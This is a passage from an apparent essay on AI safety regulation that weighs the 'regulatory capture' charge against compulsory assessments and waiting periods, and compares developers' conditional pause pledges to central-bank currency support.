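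David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Safety rules can have this effect even when nobody intends it. If compulsory assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 4% from one earning $500 million. Companies that help write the rules may also choose tests that suit their own models.

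The waiting period, by contrast, falls hardest on the company with the strongest model, which would have to delay using it while rivals could catch up. So the charge is more convincing against the paperwork than against the waiting period. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does for its main duties, and by having someone other than the leading companies design the tests.

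Denmark can hope for more reliable support than any of these proposals offers a developer. The ECB can create euros to buy kroner, and the krone is tiny beside the euro, so helping Denmark would cost it little. A rival that supports a developer's pause has to pause too, giving up sales and progress. It will be most tempted to withdraw its support when the next model looks most valuable, which may also be when models are most dangerous. The Bundesbank kept a way out of its promise to help other currencies, and clauses in OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's current policy would give those companies a way out of their own promises.
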